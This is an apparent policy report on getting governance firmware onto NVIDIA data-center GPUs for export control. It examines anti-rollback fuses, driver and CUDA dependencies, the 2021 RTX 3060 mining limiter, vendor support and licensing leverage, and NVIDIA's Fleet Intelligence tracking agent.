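| Every week | 64 weeks | 21 weeks |

NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists ten releases, from version 1.0.0, whose packages date from March 2023, to version 26.07.2 of July 2026. If every release after the first had raised the minimum, NVIDIA would have used nine steps in 40 months. At that rate, 64 single fuses would last almost 24 years and triple fuses nearly eight, both longer than most operators will keep an H100.

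Some fields on DRIVE have only 16 fuses, while Jetson's field for its main startup configuration and Caliptra's field for its own firmware each have 128. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a field of 255. When a Caliptra field runs out, the chip keeps enforcing the last minimum version, but the vendor can no longer raise it. Jetson also saves fuses by using them only for one signed configuration file, which lists the minimum versions of 15 other startup components. Because the fuses prevent anyone from restoring an old copy of this file, its minimums continue to block older versions of those components.

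A vendor that wanted to make a location check permanent would need to raise the minimum firmware version only once, to exclude every release without the check. It would need to raise it again each time somebody found a way around the check, to exclude the vulnerable release. Fuses are therefore unlikely to run short unless the vendor raises the minimum out of habit.

### What NVIDIA documents for cars, robots and data centers

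NVIDIA describes fuse-based anti-rollback in detail for DRIVE and Jetson. Its public documentation for data-center GPUs contains much less.

| Product | What NVIDIA documents | Do fuses enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE (cars) | A minimum made by adding two fuse fields | Yes |
| Jetson Orin (robots and devices) | A counter that allows up to 128 increases | Yes |
| Switch trays in data-center racks | Security chips that report the state of anti-rollback fuses | The fuses exist, but NVIDIA does not list the minimums |
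| DGX H100 | A procedure for forcing a downgrade | NVIDIA mentions no fuse |
| HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 with Secure AI | No supported return to 1.7.1 or earlier | NVIDIA does not say |

DRIVE has two fuse fields for the firmware that NVIDIA writes. NVIDIA burns one on the production line, and no software can change it afterwards. The other can increase while the computer is in use. The boot code adds the two values to get the minimum version number it will accept. If NVIDIA set the first field to 5 at the factory and the second has since reached 3, the minimum is 8, and an image numbered 7 won't start.

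Adding the values lets NVIDIA give newly made chips a higher minimum without using up any of the fuses reserved for later. An old image can therefore run on one chip and fail on a newer chip of the same model. NVIDIA writes the factory field only once, so the field can use binary, and its seven fuses can hold any value up to 127. The 32 fuses reserved for later form a thermometer code and can add at most 32.

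The minimum firmware version on a DRIVE computer can rise in service only if the device maker has opted in by burning a separate fuse. If that fuse is still 0, the startup software skips the increase. A vendor of governance firmware would probably leave this choice out, or burn the opt-in fuse itself before sale.

DRIVE also shows why it matters which software checks the version. In some cases the software that loads an image checks its version number first. In others the image checks itself after it starts, so images released before the vendor added the check can still run. A chip already on the market has fixed boot code in read-only memory. If that code doesn't compare versions, firmware that runs later in the boot process has to, and an operator might restore an old version of that firmware, then old versions of everything it protected.

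None of this shows that an H100 has the same fields or follows the same rules, but two NVIDIA documents on data-center hardware offer some evidence. *eRoT Measurements* lists what the EROT, a separate security chip on some boards, reports on the switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack. The list includes anti-rollback fuses for the firmware of the EROT and of the component it guards, along with the component's security version number. A firmware inventory published in 2024 shows that each H100 in a DGX also has an EROT. That EROT plausibly works the same way, but the switch-tray documentation doesn't cover the H100.

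Fuses on some Hopper GPUs can also change after sale. NVIDIA uses them to switch off faulty memory channels permanently, so that the GPU can stay in service instead of being replaced. Burning a fuse on an installed H100 is therefore physically possible, at least for repairs.

### Downgrading a DGX H100

NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* explains how to install older firmware on the DGX H100. Staff first confirm that the package contains the version they want. They then use the BMC password to turn on a setting called ForceUpdate, check that it is on, run the ordinary update with the older package, and turn the setting off again. The procedure was still in the DGX H100 guide in July 2026, and the guide for the newer DGX B200 has a chapter with the same title.

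ForceUpdate makes the update tool skip its comparison of version numbers. That comparison is meant to prevent accidental downgrades. Anyone with the password can turn it off, but no BMC setting could change the result of a fuse check inside the chip. The published procedure suggests that NVIDIA expects at least some downgrades to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that every component will accept every older version.

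Retimers are small chips that clean up signals between other components, and from the July 2026 release onward, their firmware fails to install during a rollback. NVIDIA calls this "a design limitation" and adds that the retimer firmware has the same version number in the older packages, so a security version number is unlikely to be the cause. Operators lose nothing, since they would have ended up with the same retimer version anyway.

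### Does the 1.8.0 notice describe a hardware block?

Secure AI is NVIDIA's name for confidential computing on its GPUs. On the compatibility page, NVIDIA tells customers who use Secure AI with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later that rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This is the notice that looks most like anti-rollback on a data-center GPU, but NVIDIA gives no reason for it there and doesn't mention fuses or a security version number.

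"Not supported" could mean that the chip will reject the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA has not tested the result and won't help if something breaks. NVIDIA's other uses of the phrase don't settle which meaning applies. NVIDIA also uses it in the heading for the retimer problem, where the rollback does fail. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* use the phrase for downgrades of a network card to releases before 40.45.1020, again without explaining it.

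NVIDIA's documentation for ordinary DGX servers is evidence against a block on every H100. *Version 25.10.1* and the December 2025 release both contain GPU tray package 1.8.1, and neither page warns that the update is irreversible. If 1.8 firmware had burned a fuse on every H100 that ran it, NVIDIA's downgrade procedure could no longer install older GPU firmware on any of those servers. NVIDIA documents the harmless retimer failure, so it would probably have documented this one too.

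The notice also has a simpler explanation. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list firmware 1.8.0 as the minimum for running H100s in one of the confidential-computing modes. A server that went back to 1.7.1 would fall below that minimum, so NVIDIA could reasonably refuse to support it even if the GPU accepted the old firmware.

The notice therefore establishes only that the rollback is unsupported. A hardware block is still possible, particularly one limited to servers using Secure AI, but NVIDIA has not documented one. A regulator relying on the 1.8.0 cutoff should ask NVIDIA whether the firmware raises a fused minimum, and for which components. An operator should treat the update as permanent until NVIDIA answers or the operator has tried the rollback on a board it is willing to lose.

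### What the NIST guidelines ask for

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), the best-known US guidance on the subject, sets out ways to protect firmware from unauthorized changes, detect such changes and recover from them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as SP 800-193 for manufacturers that build these protections and buyers who want to ask for them. As guidance, it does not by itself require any vendor to add anti-rollback.

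Its rollback requirement, which CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* reproduces, is that the update mechanism must be capable of preventing unauthorized updates to "an earlier authentic version that has a security weakness". This does not rule out an authorized return to an older version, or an unauthorized return to one that has no security weakness.

A vendor would have to stretch the requirement to justify blocking a release only because it lacks a location check, since that release may be secure from the operator's point of view. NIST's guidance is about protecting a computer from attackers. Intel likewise presents the minimum revision on its network adapters as an option customers can turn on to block someone else from installing older firmware. In governance firmware, the minimum restrains the operator itself. If a regulator wants that, it should say so in its own rule instead of citing NIST.

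If release B fixes a serious vulnerability and also adds a location check, a vendor can legitimately block release A on security grounds, which also makes the location check permanent. Operators would have good reason to be suspicious of the bundling. The vendor could reduce that suspicion by also publishing a patched version of A with a security version number high enough for the accelerator to accept.

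### Caliptra and the owner's signature

Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware and reports what is running. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), it began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA govern it. The H100's documented startup uses NVIDIA's own FSP and EROT, so Caliptra matters mainly for later chips.

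Caliptra's own firmware needs two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the owner. The owner's signature provides less control without an optional fuse field, because the chip then takes the owner's public key from the firmware image each time it powers up. Anyone who could deliver a genuine vendor image could sign it with their own key, and the chip would start it, although its attestation would reveal the unfamiliar key.

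If the chip instead holds a hash of the owner's key in fuses, it will start only firmware that both the vendor and that owner have signed, so the owner can veto new firmware. A vendor cannot add a location check to Caliptra's firmware through an automatic update, or by obtaining the BMC password, because the chip would reject an image without the owner's signature. On leased servers, however, the leasing company might hold the key, and therefore the veto, instead of the operator.

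Once the owner has signed a release and that release has raised the minimum security version number, the chip rejects older releases below that minimum, even if the owner signs them again. The owner cannot run a replacement it wrote itself either, because the vendor would have to sign it. An operator that receives a Caliptra-based chip should therefore check a release's security version number and the minimum it requests before signing, as well as testing its features.

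A used chip keeps its minimum firmware version when it is sold. If an operator installed the location check through an update that raised the minimum, a smuggler who later bought the operator's accelerators could not start them on firmware from before the check. This is one of the few ways a lawful operator's cooperation would restrict a later, unlawful operator.

Caliptra also includes a fuse that turns anti-rollback off. CHIPS Alliance intends it for development and manufacturing, and warns manufacturers never to burn it on production devices. The chip's attestation covers the state of this fuse, so an outsider can check whether the chip enforces its minimum firmware version. A skilled attacker with physical possession of a chip may be able to defeat any of these protections.

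### What operators lose

The main drawback of anti-rollback for honest operators is that they can no longer undo a faulty release on their own. In 2018, Intel's faulty Spectre microcode caused reboots. Operators could return to the previous version within days, while Intel took weeks to release a correction. If the update had also raised the minimum version the chip would accept, operators would have had to wait for Intel or live with the reboots.

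The possible loss is much larger than the cost of installing an update. Assume, as before, a 2% chance that a release idles the example operator's whole fleet. If the operator can restore the old release in two hours, the expected loss is about two and a half minutes per GPU. If it has to wait five weeks for a fix, which is how long Meta's engineers took to prepare one for a serious fault, the expected loss is 16.8 hours per GPU, or about $275,000 for the fleet at $2 per GPU-hour. This is close to a worst case, because most faults affect only some servers or some workloads.

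Trying the release on a few servers first limits the loss, because only those servers become unable to return to the older firmware. But some faults, like the one in the ConnectX-7 network card, appear only after a long period of running, and by then the operator may have updated every server.

A vendor can help by releasing the new function before it raises the minimum version, as in the three-release example. It might publish the location check in January and raise the minimum in April, after operators have had time to find faults. During those three months, an operator could install the check for an inspection and remove it the next day. A regulator has to decide whether that is acceptable, and for a first release of untested governance firmware it probably is. Briefly losing location reports does less harm than breaking thousands of GPUs, which would also turn cautious operators against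 later updates.

The vendor can still return to older firmware when the operator can't, by giving the old code a higher security version number and signing it as a new release. CHIPS Alliance notes that a mistaken increase in the minimum version number is irreversible and that recovery requires a release numbered at or above that minimum, but that release can contain old code. Anti-rollback thus moves the decision to go back from the operator to the vendor. Before accepting anti-rollback, an operator should want a written promise of how quickly the vendor will publish such a release if something goes wrong.

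Spare parts are another difficulty. An operator that has tested release A with its own software may want every board in a cluster to run that release. If replacement boards arrive with a minimum version newer than A, the operator has to update the rest of the cluster or run a mix of versions.

### Chips that never ran the update

Fuses can prevent a return to old firmware only after newer firmware has run. The minimum version the chip accepts rises when code on the chip burns a fuse, and the old release has no instruction to burn one for a version that didn't exist when the vendor signed it. If NVIDIA published firmware with a much higher minimum, GPUs that never started it would keep running the release they already have.

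Anti-rollback is therefore effective against an operator that installs governance firmware for an inspection and intends to remove it afterwards. It does not stop an operator from refusing the firmware from the start, and may make refusal more common. An operator that could go back to its older firmware might agree to try a location check for a month. If starting the new firmware once rules out going back, the same operator has a reason to wait until other companies have tried it or until somebody forces it to install the firmware.

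A minimum also covers only the firmware that carries the corresponding number. If NVIDIA put a location check in both the VBIOS and the GSP firmware but protected only the VBIOS, cloud customers could still load GSP firmware from 2024. If NVIDIA protected both, then once one customer's newer driver raised the GSP minimum, another customer's old disk image would no longer start the GPU. The cloud company would have to warn all its customers before the first of them used the new driver.

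Newly made chips are the exception, since a manufacturer can burn the higher minimum into the fuses before sale, as NVIDIA does on DRIVE. Replacement boards could slowly spread that minimum through an existing fleet. If the example operator replaced 5% of its boards at random each year, 23% of its GPUs would have the higher minimum after five years. The other 77% could still run firmware without the location check, unless something else had persuaded or forced the operator to start the newer release on them.

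## Making new drivers and software depend on new firmware

An operator that keeps its GPUs on old firmware may still want new software. New software often requires a newer driver, which may include governance firmware or fail to start without it. Unlike a fuse, this dependency can affect chips that have never run the new firmware. But the operator can keep the old firmware if any one of the requirements linking the software to the new firmware is loose enough, and NVIDIA has relaxed some of them for customers who dislike changing drivers.

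### From a new model to a new VBIOS

The driver needed to run a trained model depends on the framework that runs it, a programming library such as PyTorch, and not on the model itself, which is a large file of numbers. Developers build each version of a framework with a particular CUDA release, and that release needs a sufficiently recent driver. Red Hat's *RHAIIS*, a support article about the company's software for serving models, describes customers who could not run NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B or another recent model, GLM 5.2, because their NVIDIA driver was too old.

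A newer driver comes with newer GSP firmware. In instructions reproduced in Debian's changelog, NVIDIA tells users of driver 535.261.03 to run the open-source kernel module only with GSP firmware and libraries from the same release. The driver may also need a newer VBIOS.

| What the operator wants | What it needs | Will an older version do? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | A framework version that can run it | Rarely |
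| A new framework | The CUDA release it was built with | Often, within one CUDA generation |
| CUDA 13 | Driver 580 or newer | On some older drivers, with an extra package |
| Driver 580 | GSP firmware from the same release | No |
| Driver 580 on certain Hopper GPUs | VBIOS 96.00.68.00 or newer | No |

The strict requirements are at the bottom of the table, close to the hardware. Those above them are looser, which lets many operators avoid installing a new driver.

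### Where an old driver can run new software

Before CUDA 11, each new CUDA release needed a newer driver. Under the looser rule in NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility*, programs built with any CUDA 11 release can run on driver 450 or newer, CUDA 12 programs on 525 or newer, and CUDA 13 programs on 580 or newer. Driver 525 came out in November 2022, so an operator who kept it could still run programs built with CUDA 12.9 in 2025.

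The rule has exceptions. Some new features need changes in both CUDA and the driver, and programs that use them on an old driver get an error. Programs that contain PTX, an intermediate code that the driver translates for the GPU, also fail on older drivers. Developers can avoid the PTX problem by compiling for the H100 in advance, but an operator running somebody else's program may not be able to.

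An operator can even move to the next CUDA generation without changing its driver. NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* describes a package of newer program libraries that run on an older kernel module. The package for CUDA 13.5 takes its libraries from driver 620, released in November 2026, and works on driver 535, a branch that began in June 2023. The package contains no GSP firmware, so if NVIDIA had put a location check in driver 620's GSP firmware, an operator could run CUDA 13.5 programs this way without loading the check onto its chips.

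NVIDIA's forward compatibility packages let newer CUDA releases run on older drivers. NVIDIA offers them because data centers test drivers rigorously before installing them and may not want to repeat the work for every major version. NVIDIA also decides which drivers each package supports. Driver 570, for example, works with the packages up to CUDA 13.4 but not with the one for 13.5. A vendor could push operators toward governance firmware by having new packages support only drivers that include it. Operators would keep the packages they already had, so the change would affect them only when they wanted a framework that needed a later CUDA release.

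For confidential computing, NVIDIA (2025) supported neither of these forms of compatibility as of its August 2025 release notes, though it said it might add them later. Customers who needed both confidential computing and a new CUDA release therefore needed a new driver too.

### The H100s that needed a newer VBIOS

Confidential computing software also needed a newer VBIOS in one documented case. In the developer-forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, an H100 user following NVIDIA's deployment guide got stuck at the version check because the guide required VBIOS 96.00.68.00.00 and the board had 96.00.30.00.01. Another user reported the same problem with the same version, and both asked NVIDIA for help. A hardware vendor solved the problem for one of them by supplying the latest VBIOS. A reply in the thread confirmed that customers should arrange all VBIOS updates through their hardware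 vendor.

An owner who wants the update may still have to wait for a server supplier to provide it. If NVIDIA used a VBIOS to deliver a governance function, it would need every server maker to publish the file promptly. Someone who bought H100s from a smuggler may have no supplier to ask for the file.

The users in the thread could have kept their old VBIOS by giving up confidential computing. For some boards that is no longer enough. NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), the notes for an August driver, warns that the driver will not start on Hopper GPUs of "subrevision 3" if the VBIOS is older than 96.00.68.00. NVIDIA's notes for a January release, *Version 570.211.01(Linux)* (2026), and for a February release in the long-term 580 branch (NVIDIA, 2026) give the same minimum. None of the notes explains why or lists the products with that subrevision.

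The minimum VBIOS version for confidential computing has since risen. By August 2025 an H100 needed 96.00.D9.00, which is later than 96.00.68.00 because the version numbers are hexadecimal. The minimum for ordinary use did not change. NVIDIA has thus been willing to require newer firmware for an optional feature than for ordinary use. A vendor could likewise require governance firmware for a feature that many customers want, with less risk of disabling a working fleet.

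A driver's minimum firmware requirement is also much easier to undo than a fuse. If a new driver does not start on an old VBIOS, the operator can reinstall the previous driver and lose only what the new one offered.

### GSP firmware or VBIOS?

Demand for new software would spread a location check differently depending on whether the vendor put it in the GSP firmware or the VBIOS.

| | In the GSP firmware | In the VBIOS |
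|---|---|---|
| How it arrives | With a driver update | In a separate update, usually from the server maker |
| Who installs it | Whoever installs the driver, including a cloud customer | The operator |
| Why they would install it | They want software that needs the new driver | A driver or feature they want has a minimum VBIOS |
| If they use a compatibility package instead | The old GSP firmware stays | The old VBIOS stays |
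| If they go back to the old driver | The check disappears | The check stays |

Most operators would have little reason to install a VBIOS with a location check unless a driver required it. The vendor could therefore release the VBIOS and then a driver that does not start without it. This would be especially effective at cloud companies whose customers bring their own drivers. A customer that wants new software puts the new driver in its disk image, finds that the driver will not start on the rented GPU, and complains. The cloud company then has a commercial reason to update the VBIOS, even if no regulator has asked it to.

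If the driver came out before the VBIOS it needs, customers' programs would fail before the cloud company could schedule maintenance. Meta needed about four months to get a vendor's network-card firmware onto 90% of its servers, so a vendor should probably publish the VBIOS at least six months before the driver.

### What the open-source kernel modules let an operator change

NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules since driver 515, released in May 2022. Its newest systems, Grace Hopper and Blackwell, require these open modules, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Transitions To Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*. An operator can read the code, change it and build its own version, as long as the source matches the rest of the driver package. For example, the operator could change how the server communicates with the GPU or what the server records about the GPU.

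Much of what people think of as NVIDIA's driver runs on the GSP. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's explanation that its driver has one part on the server's main processor and another on the GSP. NVIDIA supplies the GSP part as a binary file without source code, and Nouveau, an independent open-source driver, can load the same file. An operator could therefore replace NVIDIA's kernel module with someone else's and still depend on firmware that only NVIDIA can sign. The VBIOS and the FSP's firmware would also remain signed.

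A vendor that wants to enforce a minimum VBIOS version against a determined operator should put the version check in signed firmware, because a check in the open kernel module would mainly affect operators who follow the instructions. NVIDIA does not say where its current VBIOS minimum takes effect. The minimum may not be a deliberate check, since the newer driver could need something that the older VBIOS lacks.

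The move to open modules helps a vendor by removing one way to run without GSP firmware. According to NVIDIA's manual, driver 575.64 can run without that firmware, and so would also run without any governance function inside it. The open modules depend on the GSP, as a comment quoting NVIDIA says in the Phoronix forum thread *NVIDIA Transitioning To Official, Open-Source Linux GPU Kernel Driver*, so systems that must use them don't have that option.

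### How long a 2024 driver lasts

NVIDIA groups driver releases into branches, such as R580 for all releases numbered 580. NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* promises one year of bug and security fixes for a production branch and three years for a long-term support branch. New-feature branches, which appear about every quarter, are for early adopters and come with no such promise.

The end dates below for R535, R580 and R595 are from NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. The other dates are from endoflife.date, a community-maintained table, which lists an end date for R580 two months later than NVIDIA's.

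| Branch | Type | First Linux release | Fixes end | Newest CUDA release it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2023 | June 2026 | 13.5, with a package |
| R550 | Production | February 2024 | April 2025 | 12.9 |
| R570 | Production | January 2025 | January 2026 | 13.4, with a package |
| R580 | Long-term | August 2025 | June 2028 | 13.5 |
| R595 | Production | March 2026 | March 2027 | 13.5 |
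| R620 | Long-term | November 2026 | November 2029 | 13.5 |

Suppose the example operator installed R550 when its servers arrived in 2024 and chose to keep it. Its H100s could run their existing programs until the hardware failed, because nothing in the driver expires. But NVIDIA published the last R550 fixes in April 2025, and in August 2025 it released CUDA 13.0, which R550 cannot run. NVIDIA's compatibility packages don't cover R550, because the branch has ended. By December 2026 the operator would have gone almost 20 months without fixes and 16 months without access to the current CUDA generation.

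An operator that had chosen the older long-term branch, R535, would be better off. It would have received fixes until 2026, and with a compatibility package it could still run programs built with CUDA 13.5. But every fix comes as a new driver release with its own GSP firmware, so an operator that wants to keep its 2024 GSP firmware unchanged has to go without fixes from the start.

#### What the operator loses each year

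At NVIDIA's normal pace, the operator misses about four sets of security fixes a year. Four Dell advisories from 2025 and 2026 list a total of 18 vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's display driver: seven in *DSA-2025-241* (2025), three in *DSA-2025-353* (2025), three in *DSA-2026-015* (2026) and five in *DSA-2026-169* (2026). These advisories cover desktops and laptops, and some of the flaws may not affect a Linux server, so nine a year is only a rough guide. As with Spectre, the flaws matter most to a cloud company that lets strangers run programs on its hardware.

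The operator also misses new features. R550 came with CUDA 12.4. NVIDIA's compatibility list includes ten later CUDA releases, or between three and four a year. R550 can run most programs built with the first four. The other six belong to CUDA 13.

The loss of speed is harder to estimate, because many improvements come from the libraries above the driver. NVIDIA lists the performance of the latest CUDA release among the benefits of running newer CUDA on an older driver. It has also documented a communication library that made some confidential-computing applications up to 10% slower, which a newer version of the library fixed. An operator on R535 can probably get much of the speedup without a new driver, but one on R550 gets none of the improvements that need CUDA 13.

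Even a small speedup would be worth far more than the cost of an update. If newer software made the example fleet 1% faster, the operator would gain about 718,000 GPU-hours a year, worth $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is more than 40 times the $33,000 in rent it would lose during one firmware update. An operator whose programs would run faster would need a strong objection to the governance function to refuse the update.

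#### How soon a new requirement would take effect

If NVIDIA added a location check only to its next driver branch, operators could avoid it for years by staying on R620, which would receive fixes until November 2029. A new CUDA generation might push them to upgrade sooner. The first driver branches for CUDA 11, 12 and 13 came out in June 2020, November 2022 and August 2025, 29 and 33 months apart. At that pace, the next generation would arrive in the first half of 2028, but a compatibility package might let R620 run it.

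NVIDIA could shorten the wait to a few months by adding the location check to the quarterly fixes for every branch it still maintains. It already updates several branches together, and in October 2026 it published new releases of R580 and R595 one day apart. If the check came with these fixes, operators would have to accept it to get security updates. Some would go without the updates instead, which would make their servers less secure and give the regulator no new information.

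### The mining limiter of 2021

NVIDIA has already tied a driver, a VBIOS and a chip together to restrict what customers could do. In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant repeating a calculation in the hope of earning new coins. That February, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a $329 gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its mining speed, from 45–50 million calculations per second to about 25 million, according to Notebookcheck.

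NVIDIA told the technology press that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explains that it relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the VBIOS. In principle, someone who altered one of these would still have to get past the other two.

Less than a month after the launch, NVIDIA itself lifted the limit with driver 470.05, which it released to developers and people who test preview versions of Windows. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, the driver's main attraction was CUDA support in the part of Windows that runs Linux programs, but it lacked the complete limiter code. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, confirmed that the card could now mine at full speed. NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said in TechRadar's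 *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

NVIDIA removed the driver from its site, but copies stayed available elsewhere. Nobody had needed to break any protection to use it. The handshake did not block the driver, evidently because the driver, the chip and the VBIOS were all genuine.

NVIDIA updated the Ethereum mining limiter and made 466.27 the minimum driver for RTX 3060 cards leaving the factory from mid-May 2021, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reports. Despite its lower number, 466.27 was newer than the faulty driver, 470.05, so the later cards could not use 470.05. Owners of earlier cards could keep using it. The limiter lost its purpose when Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

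A signed release that lacks a restriction stays usable on every chip that accepts it unless the vendor revokes it, for instance by blowing a fuse on the chip. Withdrawing the download doesn't change what the chip accepts. The RTX 3060's restriction was undermined by a single mistaken release. A location check on the H100 would be easier to avoid from the start, because NVIDIA has published years of H100 drivers with no documented location check, and operators already have copies of them.

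The vendor's engineers will also need test versions of governance firmware with the governance function switched off, much like the internal code that ended up in driver 470.05. NVIDIA could sign these versions with a separate key that works only on development boards, so a leaked copy would not run on customers' chips.

### Does a stable workload need new software?

An operator that runs the same programs every year could fairly say that none of this affects it. A hospital group, for example, might use one approved model to read scans and not want to change anything around it. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* says that programs built with older CUDA releases continue to run on all the hardware that the driver supports. NVIDIA also accepts in *CUDA Compatibility* that data centers may test and update their drivers on a different schedule from their applications.

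The hospital mainly loses security fixes, which may be a small loss if outsiders can't run programs on its servers. A new operating system might eventually force it to change the driver, since NVIDIA's notes for R595 include Ubuntu 26.04 and those for R570 do not. But a hospital that doesn't want new software may not want a new operating system either. For an operator like this one, the objection is correct, and making new drivers depend on governance firmware will not get that firmware onto its GPUs.

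Most large AI operators are in a different position. A company that trains its own models changes its framework often, and a cloud company has to offer what its customers want. Even a company that only serves other people's models will want to offer recent ones, and some Red Hat customers found that an old driver prevented this. A workload that is stable in December 2026 may change within a year.

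Large operators can also divide their fleets. The example operator has a separate driver installation on each of its 1,024 servers. If 300 of those servers only ran one finished program, the operator could leave them on an old driver and update the other 724. The need for new software would then raise firmware uptake to only about 71%, even though the operator had never announced a refusal.

Servers that have not been updated matter as much for export control as those that have, because an H100 on a 2024 driver can still do as many calculations per second as it could in 2024. Someone holding smuggled chips has an easier choice than the hospital, because for now they can run new software without any governance firmware. NVIDIA's drivers are free to download, and R580 runs the current CUDA generation with no documented location check.

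The pressure to update also ends when NVIDIA stops releasing drivers for a chip. R580 is the last driver branch that supports Volta, the generation of NVIDIA's 2017 V100 accelerator, and fixes for that branch end in 2028. After that, NVIDIA will have no new V100 drivers in which to include a governance function. If the H100, which came out in 2022, gets the same 11 years of support, NVIDIA can reach it through new drivers until about 2033.

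## Support, warranty and sales terms as pressure to update

Besides new drivers, an operator needs its vendor to deal with failed boards, explain faults and sell it more GPUs as it grows. Without changing anything on the chip, the vendor can make any of this conditional on installing governance firmware. If the operator refuses, its existing GPUs will keep running, so it feels the pressure only when it next needs something from the vendor.

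| What the vendor withholds | When the operator notices | Who can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical support | At the next fault it can't fix | Companies with their own engineers |
| Security fixes | At the next serious flaw | Owners of isolated clusters |
| Replacement parts | When a board fails | Owners with spares or a repair shop |
| Software licenses | At renewal | Users of free software |
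| Partner status | When it looks for customers or chips | Anyone who doesn't sell cloud services |
| Future chips | At the next order | Companies that aren't growing, and buyers who use intermediaries |

### Support and security fixes

Some server makers could use their existing support terms to press customers to install governance firmware. To stay eligible for ProSupport, Dell's paid support plan, customers have had to keep their machines at minimum release levels that Dell specifies and install updates as Dell directs, according to its service descriptions. Hewlett Packard Enterprise also expects its support customers to install critical firmware updates promptly. These terms predate any talk of governance firmware, but if Dell named a VBIOS with a location check as the minimum for its H100 servers, an operator that refused it could lose support without any change to its contract. The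 operator might argue that the clause is meant to keep the machines working, and a large customer could probably negotiate an exception.

NVIDIA has sold the DGX H100 with three years of hardware and software support. If the example operator's servers are DGX machines from 2024, that support ends in 2027, and the renewal would be a natural time to make support conditional on installing updates. Adding that condition earlier would take away something the operator had already paid for, which is what PlayStation owners sued Sony over.

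Withholding security fixes is a poor way to spread firmware. In 2014 Hewlett-Packard limited some startup-firmware updates for its ProLiant servers to customers with a warranty or a support contract. A vendor that did the same with governance firmware would keep it from the people least likely to have a contract, including the holders of smuggled chips. The vendor should instead publish the firmware openly and withhold something else. Refusing fixes to a cloud company also exposes that company's customers, who had no say.

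### Replacement boards and independent repair

Supplying replacement parts gives the vendor more leverage. If 5% of the example operator's boards failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would be short about 410 GPUs by the end of the first year. If the failures were spread evenly, it would lose about 1.8 million GPU-hours that year, worth $3.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, compared with about $33,000 to install an update.

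Independent repair weakens this pressure. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing NVIDIA AI chips, including models that US rules bar from China. One of them said it could repair up to 500 a month, and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. At the higher price, 410 repairs would cost about $1.1 million, less than a third of the lost rent. A repaired board may also keep its old VBIOS, unlike a replacement.

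A lawful operator in Malaysia could not send its H100s to Shenzhen for repair without running into the same export rules, so it would need a repair shop somewhere else. Someone holding smuggled chips in China can have them repaired in Shenzhen. Withholding parts therefore hurts a lawful operator that refuses updates more than it hurts a smuggler.

### Software licenses

NVIDIA sells a software and support package, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, at a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year. Some H100 cards came with a five-year subscription. NVIDIA could refuse to renew subscriptions for fleets with outdated firmware, but an operator that relies on free frameworks such as PyTorch would lose little without the package, and at list price it would save $36.9 million a year on 8,192 GPUs.

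The license for the driver itself would affect more people, because everyone who runs an NVIDIA GPU with NVIDIA's software needs a driver. NVIDIA has used a driver license to steer customers before. In late 2017 it barred most data-center use of the driver for its GeForce gaming cards, which some companies were buying as a cheap substitute for its data-center chips. NVIDIA could add a clause to the data-center driver's license that requires governance firmware. But the driver would still start on a chip without that firmware, so NVIDIA would have to find violators and threaten to sue, which might worry a listed company but would hardly worry a smuggler.

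### How Fleet Intelligence became compulsory

NVIDIA has begun to use partner status and sales to get operators to install a location tool. Its Fleet Intelligence service runs a small program, called an agent, on the operator's servers, and the agent reports to NVIDIA's cloud. When NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, it said that the service was opt-in and customer-installed, and that the agent could read GPU data but not change GPU settings. The neoclouds Lambda and IREN were among the early users. NVIDIA made the service generally available at no charge in May 2026.

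The first known condition applied only to Southeast Asia. On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers there had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become NVIDIA Cloud Partners, an official status. On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States.

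An optional service became a requirement for part of the market in less than a year. Operators will probably remember this when a vendor next offers a voluntary governance function, and some may refuse it because they expect it to become compulsory.

### What the agent collects

For a vendor in a hurry, Fleet Intelligence has large advantages over a firmware update. It is ordinary software on the host computer. Staff install it with a Linux package manager, and a server appears in the dashboard one to five minutes after the agent starts, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. It doesn't change the VBIOS or the GSP firmware, and staff don't have to stop a training run for two hours to install it. It should use less than 1% of the server's main processor and less than 500 megabytes of memory.

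NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent sends. For each GPU, this includes the serial number, model, VBIOS version and driver version. For each server, it includes the public and private network addresses, the operating system and the time of the last restart. The agent also reports hardware status, such as clock speeds, memory use and memory errors.

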